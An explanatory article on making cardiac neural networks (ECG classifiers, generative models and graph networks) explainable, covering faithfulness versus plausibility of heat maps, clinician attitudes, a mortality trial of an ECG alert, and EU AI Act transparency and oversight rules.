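# Explaining generative and graph neural networks in cardiology

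## What are generative and graph models of the heart, and why are they hard to read?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. Training adjusts many internal numbers, called parameters, until the program's outputs fit the examples. In cardiology, the examples are mostly electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and heart images from ultrasound and other scanners. The outputs are diagnoses, measurements and estimates of risk.

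Generative models are networks that produce new data similar to the data they learned from, such as an artificial ECG or heart ultrasound video. Graph neural networks (GNNs) work on a set of points joined by links, where the points might be the 12 views of the heart in a standard ECG. Both are hard to read because someone can see every parameter and still not know why a patient got a given result. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to find the reason. Researchers also use generative models to explain other networks.

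### The electrocardiogram and the ejection fraction

For a standard ECG, a technician sticks ten electrodes on the patient's limbs and chest, and the machine combines their voltages into 12 "leads". Here, a lead is a recording of the heart's electrical activity from one angle, not a wire, and it usually lasts ten seconds.

A normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of shapes on an electrocardiogram (ECG). The P wave comes first, a small bump that marks the electrical activation of the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex follows, a tall spike lasting about a tenth of a second, as activation spreads through the ventricles, the lower chambers. The ST segment is the normally flat stretch after it, while the ventricles are still active, and the T wave marks their electrical recovery. Cardiologists look for departures from this pattern. A QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds suggests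 a fault in the heart's conduction system. A raised ST segment can mean a heart attack, but inflammation around the heart or harmless variation can also raise it.

The leads help locate a problem in the heart. Leads II, III and aVF face the bottom (inferior) wall. V1 and V2 face the septum, the wall between the two ventricles, V3 and V4 face the front, and I, aVL, V5 and V6 face the left side. A raised ST segment in II, III and aVF therefore suggests damage in the inferior wall. An explanation of an ECG network can highlight the wrong wave, or the right wave in the wrong lead.

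Some networks take the full ten-second recording as input, and others take a median beat, one representative heartbeat computed from all the beats in the recording. The median beat is less noisy, but it leaves out the rhythm, so it can't show an irregular pulse.

The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A typical left ventricle holds about 142 millilitres when full and about 47 after it contracts, which gives an ejection fraction of roughly two thirds. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* describes a network that uses the customary bands for heart failure, in which an ejection fraction below 40% is reduced, 40% to 49% is mid-range, and 50% or more in a patient with heart failure is preserved.

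Doctors normally measure the ejection fraction with echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart. *Artificial Intelligence and the Expanding Universe of Cardio-Oncology* reports that EchoNet-Dynamic, a network that works on ultrasound video, estimates it with a mean error of 4.1%. That network also outlines the left ventricle, and a cardiologist can compare the outline with the picture. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, not its pumping, and can look orderly even when there is no pulse. A network that estimates the ejection fraction from an ECG therefore has to infer a mechanical quantity from an electrical one, and the ECG gives the cardiologist no outline to check.

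### How the models work

Many of the cardiac networks that people want explained are convolutional classifiers, which sort recordings into categories, rather than generative or graph models. When researchers use a generative model to explain another network, that network is often a classifier of this kind. Golany, Radinsky and colleagues (2022) built a typical one from 13,820 pairs of ECGs and heart ultrasounds in *Physicians and Machine-Learning Algorithm Performance in Predicting Left-Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*.

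The network's input is a grid of 12 rows, one per lead, with 5,000 voltages in each. The first layer holds 16 filters. A filter is a small patch of numbers that slides over the grid, and at each position the network multiplies the patch by the voltages under it and adds up the results. The sum is large wherever the trace resembles the patch. The next layers slide their own filters over those sums, so they respond to combinations of shapes, which become more complex with each layer. After six blocks of such layers, the network averages the results across the recording and turns the average into a probability that the ejection fraction is below 50%. The filters are set by training rather than by a person, and the only criterion is whether the final answer improves.

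A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input, such as a median beat, into a short list of numbers called latent factors, and the decoder rebuilds the beat from that list. Training makes the rebuilt beats more accurate and also keeps the factors in a smooth, well-filled range, so that values between those of two patients still decode into a believable heartbeat. Researchers can therefore change one factor step by step, decode each step, and see which part of the beat moves, which is called a latent traversal. Cardiac researchers also use the factors as a compact description of an ECG that a second, simpler model can turn into a diagnosis.

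A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an artificial ECG, and a discriminator receives real and artificial ECGs and estimates which are which. Both improve until the discriminator can hardly tell real ECGs from artificial ones. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) describes a use that applies to generative models generally, which is to supply extra examples of rare rhythms so that a classifier does not train almost entirely on common ones. A plain GAN has no encoder, so it can generate artificial ECGs but has no direct way to start from a real patient's recording, which makes it harder to use for explaining that patient's result.

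To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. An extra input can steer this process. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Ultrasound*, Tupu, Tudor and colleagues (2026) give the example of generating heart ultrasound videos with a prescribed ejection fraction, as additional training data for networks that estimate it. They also warn that models trained repeatedly on their own synthetic output gradually lose fidelity and variety.

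Large language models are also generative. They produce text one fragment at a time, with each fragment based on the text before it. In cardiology, they draft reports on ECGs and heart scans.

Graph neural networks address a different problem, which is that a grid represents the body poorly. In the usual file order of an ECG (I, II, III, aVR, aVL, aVF, V1 to V6), leads I and V6 sit at opposite ends although both face the left side of the heart, while aVF and V1 are neighbours although they face different walls. The filters in the first layer of Golany's network cover seven rows at once, so this arbitrary order affects which leads they combine. In a graph, the leads have no order. Each lead is a node that holds a few numbers summarising its trace, and edges, chosen by the designer or learned in training, join related leads.

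Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2021) describe message passing, the mechanism behind graph neural networks, in *Graph-Based Deep Learning for Medical Diagnosis and Analysis*. In each round, the network merges the numbers from each node's neighbours by averaging, summing or taking the largest, then combines the result with the node's own numbers. After a few rounds, it pools all the nodes and classifies the whole graph. The weight of an edge can come from the correlation between two signals or the distance between two places on the body. One variant, the graph attention network, computes the weights afresh for each patient. A cardiac use is diagnosis from the 12-lead ECG, with one node per lead.

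Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list readability as an advantage of graphs, because a node can stand for something a doctor recognises, such as a brain region. This applies only partly to ECG leads, because message passing mixes information between nodes. After two or three rounds, the node for lead II also holds information from most of the other leads, so a high score for that node no longer means that the evidence came from lead II.

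### Explained and explainer

A generative model can itself need explaining. If a language model writes that an ECG shows an old inferior heart attack, a cardiologist will want to know what in the recording led it to write that. If a diffusion model produces a video with an ejection fraction of 30%, a cardiologist might ask whether the model made the heart contract more weakly or only imitated the look of scans from patients with weak hearts.

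A generative model can also help explain a different network. Suppose a convolutional classifier gives a patient a high probability of low ejection fraction. The generative model can gradually alter the patient's ECG until the classifier's output drops below the threshold. The altered recording is a counterfactual, and the difference between it and the original is the explanation. For example, it might show that the result would have been normal if the T wave had been taller at a particular point. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz describe a related practice in which investigators raise the ST segment or lengthen the gap between the P wave and the QRS complex in stages and follow how the output changes. Investigators can easily alter voltages without a generative model, but this tends to produce traces that no heart could make, and doctors learn little from a classifier's response to them.

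Using a generator to produce counterfactuals for a classifier adds a second opaque network. If few patients in the generator's training data had a particular disease, it will tend to make changes typical of the common diseases, whatever the classifier relies on. An odd-looking counterfactual may therefore result from a flaw in either model.

### What opacity means in practice

Size is the most obvious obstacle. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz give the parameter counts of two ECG foundation models, which are general networks trained on large datasets and then adapted to particular tasks. ECG-FM has 90.9 million parameters and ECG-CPC has 3.8 million. ECG-CPC does better on children's ECGs and on predicting the heart's structure and function, but 3.8 million parameters are still too many for a person to follow.

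A second obstacle is that the features inside these networks have no clinical names. Cardiologists describe an ECG by features such as the PR interval, the axis and the width of the QRS complex. A filter deep in a network responds to a weighted blend of shapes across several leads, and nothing in training requires that blend to match a textbook feature. Classical statistical models cannot simply replace these networks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model*, point out that a ten-second, 12-lead ECG at 250 samples a second contains 30,000 values. A classical model with a separate curve for each value would need 30,000 curves and would still miss every pattern that depends on two leads or two moments together.

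Because the features had no names, Golany and colleagues could not tell which ones their network used, so they could not teach them to doctors. They also could not rule out that the network relied partly on artifacts of the ECG machines at their one hospital.

The third obstacle is that a doctor often cannot check the answer by eye. If a network reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers, a cardiologist can look at the trace and agree or disagree. Networks can also detect a low ejection fraction, which a cardiologist usually cannot confirm from the trace. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, trace this work to Attia and colleagues, whose 2019 network detected an ejection fraction of 35% or less with an AUROC of 0.93. (AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks cases above non-cases; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)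 They also review a network by Raghunath and colleagues that predicts death within a year. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 even on ECGs that physicians had read as normal, and cardiologists who re-examined a selection of those ECGs could not reliably find what distinguished them.

Human readers can detect some signs of a low ejection fraction in an ECG. Golany and colleagues asked three senior cardiologists and three trainees to judge from 850 ECGs alone whether the ejection fraction was below 50%. On average they reached 70% sensitivity (the share of affected patients they caught) and 70% specificity (the share of unaffected patients they cleared), while the network reached 78% on both. When the threshold was 35%, the senior cardiologists caught 91% of the affected patients, more than the network did, but wrongly flagged nearly half of the others. The six physicians also agreed with each other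 only moderately. An experienced reader can therefore form an opinion about a network's result, but that opinion is too unreliable to settle whether the result is right for a particular patient.

The same gap appears with EchoNext, a convolutional network that Pierre Elias and his team at NewYork-Presbyterian and Columbia University trained on more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and ultrasounds. It detects structural heart disease, meaning faults in the valves, walls and chambers. According to the hospital, it identified 77% of structural problems in a comparison with 13 cardiologists, who identified 64% unaided and 69% with its help. One likely reason the cardiologists did worse with the network's help than the network did alone is that they had no good way to tell when to overrule it.

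Even an ultrasound can't always show whether the network was right. Shaulian and colleagues note that patients whom Attia's network flagged despite a preserved ejection fraction were more likely to develop a weak ventricle later, so some apparent false alarms may have been early detections. Without access to the network's reasons, a doctor cannot tell whether a particular patient's result is a false alarm or an early detection.

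### Post hoc, readable by design, faithful, plausible

There are two ways to explain a model's output. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on the network after training. Its most common form is a heat map, or attribution map, which scores each point of the input by how much it supposedly contributed to the output. The other way is to build a model that is readable by design, meaning that people can inspect its working steps directly and need no separate explainer.

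Some models are only partly readable. Zhou and colleagues built a detector of structural heart disease in two stages. A deep network first converts the ECG into 71 probabilities, each for a conventional ECG diagnosis. An additive model then passes each probability through its own curve and sums the results, so a doctor can see how much each diagnosis raised or lowered the predicted risk. On more than 80,000 ECG–ultrasound pairs, the detector's AUROC was about 1% higher than that of a conventional deep network from the EchoNext group. Only the second stage is readable by design. If the network gives a patient an 80% probability of a conduction fault, the doctor can see how that probability affected the predicted risk, but not how the network arrived at it. This is still progress, because a cardiologist can check the ECG for a conduction fault.

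In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise verifying any claim that a model is inherently readable. Their example is attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input counts in some networks. Many researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that. This caution also applies to graph attention networks, which use the same kind of weights on their edges.

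Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which people tend to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in a clinic mostly means how well it agrees with what a clinician would expect. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) stresses that plausibility varies with the user's knowledge and biases, and that researchers can measure it by asking users. They cannot measure faithfulness that way because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. A panel of experts who approve of a heat map have therefore measured only its plausibility.

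Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it always leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use. There is no settled way to measure faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the existing tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

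An invented case shows how much the two qualities can differ. A hospital trains a network to detect low ejection fraction. It records patients on its heart-failure ward with an old ECG machine, which leaves a faint ripple from the 50-hertz mains supply in every trace, and outpatients with a new one that filters the ripple out. Most patients on the ward have a low ejection fraction, so the network learns to rely on the ripple, which is easier to detect than anything in the heartbeat. It scores very well on the hospital's own patients.

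Suppose a model predicts heart failure by detecting a ripple that an old ECG machine adds to its recordings. A cardiologist asks for an explanation and gets a heat map, which scores each point by how strongly the output reacts to a small change there, multiplied by the height of the trace. The ripple runs through the whole recording, so the output reacts about equally strongly everywhere, but the trace is highest at the QRS complex. The map therefore highlights the QRS complex in every beat, although the QRS complex contributed nothing to the prediction. The cardiologist knows that a wide QRS complex often goes with heart failure, finds the map convincing and accepts the result. The model would raise the same alarm, with an equally convincing map, for a healthy person recorded on the old machine, and it would miss a patient with a failing heart recorded on the new one.

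Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when somebody has to act on it, and the invented hospital is an example. Without a map, the cardiologist might have stayed suspicious. A faithful map of the same network would have coloured the whole trace evenly, including the flat stretches between beats. Most cardiologists would have taken that for a broken tool, but only the faithful map could have led them to the old machine.

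## Why do clinicians want reasons from a cardiac AI?

In the invented hospital with the old ECG machine, people need explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that suits one purpose can be useless for another. The engineers need to find out that the network relies on mains ripple. The cardiologist needs to decide whether to believe one alarm about one patient, and the patient may ask why she needs an ultrasound scan. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) lists the main purposes of explaining ECG models as finding weaknesses and biases, discovering new signs of disease, and justifying and controlling decisions.

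### What the explanation is for

Developers who want to catch a model that relies on an artefact need faithful explanations of many results, because one strange heat map could be due to chance. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from a British research hub, gives an example from brain imaging. A classifier correctly reported a tumour, but an explanation tool named ReX traced the result to the patient's eyeball. This flaw is common enough that researchers now remove eyes and skulls from scans before training. The map was useful even without a doctor consulting it at the bedside, because it reflected what the classifier used, and anyone who knew anatomy could see that this was the wrong part of the scan.

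A doctor deciding whether to overrule a model needs an explanation of that particular result, in terms she can check against the ECG trace. Suppose a network reports a probable low ejection fraction in a patient who takes digoxin, a heart drug that changes the ST segment. If the doctor knew that the network had reacted to the ST segment, she could discount the result. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes the same problem in American courts. COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust the score sensibly.

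A doctor can sometimes manage without reasons for a network's output if she knows where the network tends to fail. In a European test that Shaulian and colleagues review, a network for detecting weak ventricles did worse in patients with a fast heart rate, atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex. A doctor can recognise all three on the ECG and treat the result with more caution.

It is less clear what patients need. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications and found disagreement over informed consent, legal requirements aside. Some writers hold that patients must understand how a result came about, and others that they must understand the likely benefits and harms. Blackman and Veerapen compare an unexplained AI result to a diagnosis of an idiopathic condition, one with no known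 cause. Doctors already discuss such diagnoses with patients. To most patients, a heat map or a counterfactual about T waves would probably mean less than a plain account of how often the model is right for people like them and what the next test involves.

Researchers looking for new signs of disease need to see how the waveform changes across a whole population as the model's estimate rises. Some networks may already use such signs. Shaulian and colleagues describe a network that identifies patients with atrial fibrillation from ECGs recorded while their rhythm was normal. Another network, trained on more than 1.5 million ECGs, detects high blood potassium from leads I and II alone with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, although the textbook signs can be absent when potassium is dangerously high. An explanation could offer only a hypothesis about what these networks detect. *To explain or not to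 explain?*, a review of explainability in clinical software, warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

Using explanations to find artefacts can conflict with using them to find new signs of disease. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before they reach a trial. A developer who applied this strictly would also discard a network that had found a sign cardiologists don't yet know about, because new signs look implausible at first. A heat map alone can't distinguish an artefact from a new sign. Recordings from other hospitals and machines can, because they won't contain the mains ripple from one old machine but should contain a real sign of disease.

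### What clinicians say

For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 clinicians in England's National Health Service between December 2023 and April 2024. Eight worked in emergency medicine, five in cardiology, and five in anaesthesia or critical care. Three were general practitioners and two were newly qualified doctors. The median interview lasted 21 minutes. Participants described how they read ECGs, then looked at traces coloured by an explainable, rule-based algorithm. Cool colours marked a normal QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave), and warm colours marked a prolonged one.

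ECG machines already print an automatic interpretation, and most participants did not trust it. They described it as "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and several said their teachers had told them to ignore it. One junior doctor recalled being terrified when a machine printed a diagnosis of a major heart attack that they could not find on the trace. Less experienced doctors are in the worst position because they lack the confidence to dismiss the printout.

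The same people were optimistic about future AI. Most said they did not particularly need to understand how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate. An emergency physician said, "I actually want to know less", because of the amount of information doctors already face. Another participant said the current software is also a black box, and a third said much the same of experienced doctors, who rely partly on instinct. A few wanted explanations so they could learn an algorithm's weaknesses or reassure patients. Participants generally doubted that patients were involved enough in reading ECGs to care, and one had found that explaining things usually made patients more anxious.

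This finding is narrower than it sounds, because Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues defined explainability as understanding every step an algorithm takes to produce its output, and few doctors on a busy ward would ask for that. The participants did like the coloured traces, which showed them where to look. One said the highlighting "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". This is worrying because an unfaithful map would add the same weight.

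The sample was also small, recruited through mailing lists and word of mouth, and the researchers do not claim that it represents clinicians in general. None of the five participants from cardiology was a consultant. Participants judged an imaginary system with guaranteed accuracy, but their experience of real software was the opposite. The finding is more credible because the team was developing its own explainable algorithm and had good reason to hope for a different answer.

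Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues cite interviews in which pathologists also worried little about explanations if a tool was accurate and useful. They summarise a 2023 survey of AI in cardiovascular medicine by Schepart and colleagues, in which clinicians were broadly positive but named limited trust in the output, high costs and poor usability as barriers. Clinicians with limited trust do not necessarily want explanations, as a doctor may trust a tool that has been right about her last fifty patients.

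### Readable models or better testing?

Rudin thinks developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her central argument is that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. Even if it reproduces the model's outputs, it may rely on different features. For example, a journalists' analysis imitated COMPAS recidivism scores with a simple formula that included race, but COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

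Rudin also objects that heat maps show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In one of her examples, the map meant to explain why a photograph shows a Siberian husky is almost identical to the map for labeling it a transverse flute. The equivalent on an ECG would be a map that highlighted the same QRS complex as evidence for both a heart attack and a normal heart.

Rudin also rejects the assumption that readable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results let the team correct errors in the data, which improved performance far more. Cinà and colleagues give the medical example of a readable stroke-prediction model that matched the most accurate algorithms.

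These examples mostly involve tables of meaningful entries, such as age or the date of a cable inspection. An ECG is a long series of voltages that mean nothing individually, and Patlatzoglou and colleagues did measure a loss of accuracy when they made ECG models readable. The ethicist Alex John London, whom Blackman and Veerapen treat as the leading opponent of compulsory explanation, argues that such a loss harms patients because a less accurate test misses disease or reports disease that isn't there. Readability also does not guarantee that people will notice mistakes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an article on a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, describes an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula.

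Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that post hoc explanations cannot support decisions about individual patients and that developers should validate their models rigorously instead. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can help to describe a model's general behaviour, but a user who sees one for a single patient usually can't tell whether it makes sense, falls back on intuition and is falsely reassured. Babic and colleagues made a related point in *Science* in 2021, calling the effect "ersatz understanding" (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). On this view, explanations are useful for auditing models, but doctors treating patients need a warning about when the model is likely to be wrong.

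Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection fits images better than other data. If a map highlights a kidney, it is unclear whether the network recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. But if an explanation of a model that reads health records highlights a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that is sensible. Explanations of ECG models could be of either kind. A highlighted stretch of trace is as ambiguous as a highlighted kidney, but a doctor could judge an explanation based on the PR interval, as with the glucose level.

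They also see no need to choose between explaining a model and validating it, and *Explainable AI* (2024), a paper on what makes a good explanation in health care, takes the same position. Trials are slow and expensive, and often fail, so it makes sense to find a model's flaws beforehand. Trial results also generalize less well to new settings for AI than for drugs. Blackman and Veerapen cite a network that outperformed eye specialists in development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

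Blackman and Veerapen are not persuaded that explanations would solve this. Doctors can learn which patients a model was trained on if its developers disclose it, and a wrong answer can come with a sensible-looking explanation. Their argument seems right for differences that developers know of and record, but it doesn't cover the mains ripple, which nobody at the invented hospital would have thought to write down. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares post hoc explanation, reliance on validation and readable design, and considers readable design the most promising, so Rudin's position also has support among philosophers of medicine. Blackman and Veerapen found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one in the 34 publications they reviewed.

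### An alert that lowered mortality

The best case for doing without explanations is a randomised trial in Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which included 15,965 patients under 39 physicians at two hospitals. A network used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of death. In the intervention group, the physician received a report, and a warning if the patient's score exceeded that of 95% of a reference population. According to *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*, a newsletter's account of the trial, the network also scored the control group, but physicians saw those scores only after the trial.

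Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the intervention group died, against 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the overall result was only just statistically significant. Among the roughly 9% of patients whom the network flagged, 16% died in the intervention group and 23% in the control group, a hazard ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). These seven fewer deaths per hundred flagged patients account for nearly all of the overall difference. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, included no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

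Nobody knows exactly why the alert worked. Flagged patients in the intervention group received more intensive care, and the cardiologist Eric Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that doctors were also more aware of the risk. Deaths from heart disease among flagged patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but that accounts for only about two points of the seven-point fall in deaths from all causes. Most of the patients who seem to have benefited would therefore have died of something else. The network may simply have identified very ill patients and prompted doctors to look at them again.

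Lin and colleagues later looked for reasons for the network's score by training separate, simpler models to predict it from ordinary patient data. They found that age, heart rate and a standard early-warning score tracked it most closely. Rudin would call this a summary of the predictions, because it describes which patients scored high but not what the network detected in their ECGs.

The trial therefore gives qualified support to Ghassemi's side of the dispute. Lin and colleagues describe the intervention as a report and warning messages, which they compared with no alert, so the trial can't show whether reasons would have increased or reduced the benefit. Taiwan's National Defense Medical Center has licensed the algorithm to the manufacturer Quanta Computer, and several of the researchers may profit from its use outside military hospitals.

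Alerts do not always help. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports another randomised trial in hospital patients, in which mortality was 4.3% with the AI and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00). About 17% of patients in each group had a heart ultrasound, so the AI apparently did not change what the doctors did.

EAGLE, a trial of 22,641 primary-care patients in the United States, tested AI-guided screening for low ejection fraction. Doctors whose patients had a positive result received an email suggesting an ultrasound. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a study of clinicians in the trial, the report included a short account of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. Doctors who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining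 it got further emails. Bartusik-Aebisher, Rogóż and Aebisher (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and ECG*, report that diagnoses of low ejection fraction rose from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients.

A doctor in EAGLE could do without the network's reasons because the ultrasound would show whether the ejection fraction was low, but no scan can confirm a high risk of death. A doctor who acts on an alert about that risk relies on the trial, which showed an average benefit for patients at two Taiwanese hospitals. A hospital with different patients and ECG machines would have to test the model again before using it.

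## What explanations do regulators require?

For a network that reads ECGs, European and American regulators ask manufacturers for a lot of information about the device, such as how accurate it is and in which patients, but very little about why it gave a particular patient a particular result. The exceptions are narrow and protect the patient rather than the cardiologist. Papers on explainable AI in cardiology often cite the law as a reason for the work, assuming that regulators now require explanations of AI results, but this is mostly wrong for ECG networks.

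### How a cardiac network becomes high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Annex I includes the Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

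The first condition is easy to meet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat software as a product in its own right if the manufacturer sells it independently and it has its own intended purpose, so a stand-alone ECG network qualifies. A network built into an ECG machine counts as a safety component if its failure could endanger someone's health, and the guidelines count false negatives and false positives as failures.

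The second condition depends on the device's risk class under the MDR. Rule 11 puts software in class IIa if doctors use its information for diagnosis or treatment, and in class IIb or III if a wrong decision could do serious or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to inspect devices. According to a table by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), classes IIa, IIb and III meet the high-risk conditions and the simplest class I devices do not. Nearly every commercial network that reads ECGs for diagnosis is therefore high-risk.

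Under the same table, devices that a hospital builds for its own use under Article 5(5) of the MDR are exempt from the high-risk rules for products. If the invented hospital with the old ECG machine met the conditions of that article, its network would be exempt even though nobody outside the hospital had checked it.

### What the manufacturer must tell the hospital

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the provider (here, the manufacturer) must make the system transparent enough for the deployer (the hospital or practice) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Most of the article lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it, and any known or foreseeable circumstance that could lower that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance in particular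 groups of people and specifications for the input data. Only one item in the list mentions explaining an output. It requires the provider to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to supply information relevant to explaining its output.

A provider whose network has no explanation function thus seems to have nothing to describe. A stricter reading would require an explanation, because a doctor who doesn't know why a network reported an 82% probability of low ejection fraction has arguably not interpreted the result. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* gives this some support by citing the "opacity and complexity" of some AI systems as the reason for requiring transparency, but recitals explain a law's purpose and do not create duties. Interpreting the 82% can also mean knowing that it is above the threshold, how many patients with such a score have a weak ventricle,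 and what to do next. Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the other obligations of providers and deployers, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system. A hospital can do both without knowing what the network detected in the trace, so the less strict reading fits the wording better.

Article 13 requires manufacturers to list only known or foreseeable circumstances, so if the invented hospital had bought its network from a manufacturer, the instructions could have left out the mains ripple and still complied.

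### What the doctor must be able to do

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system in use to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", and to disregard or override it. These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

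The right to override gives the best legal argument for explanations, because a doctor who may overrule a network but has no grounds for doing so has little real control over it. Article 14 does not specify where those grounds must come from. They could come from a warning that the network is unreliable in patients with a wide QRS complex, or from a follow-up ultrasound. The phrase about available tools also suggests that the legislators expected overseers to use whatever methods exist, rather than requiring every system to come with one. A convincing but unfaithful heat map could work against Article 14 by encouraging the over-reliance that overseers are supposed to guard against.

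European standards bodies are meant to turn such general wording into technical requirements, and a manufacturer that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared. The others are still in development, so no harmonised standard yet defines "sufficiently transparent" for a cardiac device.

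### Dates, and the overlap with device law

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, citing late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the final text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), the rules for products under Annex I start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The rules for Annex III, a separate list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and education, start on 2 December 2027.

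A manufacturer that lawfully sold at least one unit of a given device type and model before the starting date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. An opaque ECG network on the market in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale indefinitely. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030.

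The AI Act adds to the MDR rather than replacing it. Lölfing, quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, calls the Act "a second layer". The MDR already requires manufacturers to validate their software and to state its performance, remaining risks and warnings in the instructions, but it does not require them to explain individual results. The AI Act adds requirements for data quality, logging and human oversight, and lets manufacturers handle AI risks within their existing risk and quality systems. The notified body that certifies the device under the MDR checks both sets of requirements in one assessment.

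This second layer may shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify cases where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may then limit the matching duties in Articles 9 to 15, which include transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). The MDR has detailed rules on instructions for use but no close counterpart to Article 14, so the Commission is more likely to limit Article 13. The 2026 amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. In December 2025 the Commission had proposed the same change for medical devices in a separate bill, but according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, the amendment moved only machinery.

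### The patient's right to an explanation

Researchers have most reason to cite Article 86 of the EU AI Act, "Right to explanation of individual decision-making". It covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so it excludes an ECG network that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Annex III includes emergency healthcare patient triage, so a network that ranks patients with chest pain in an emergency department might be covered. Under the 2026 amendment, systems that fall under both a product law and Annex III go through the product law's assessment.

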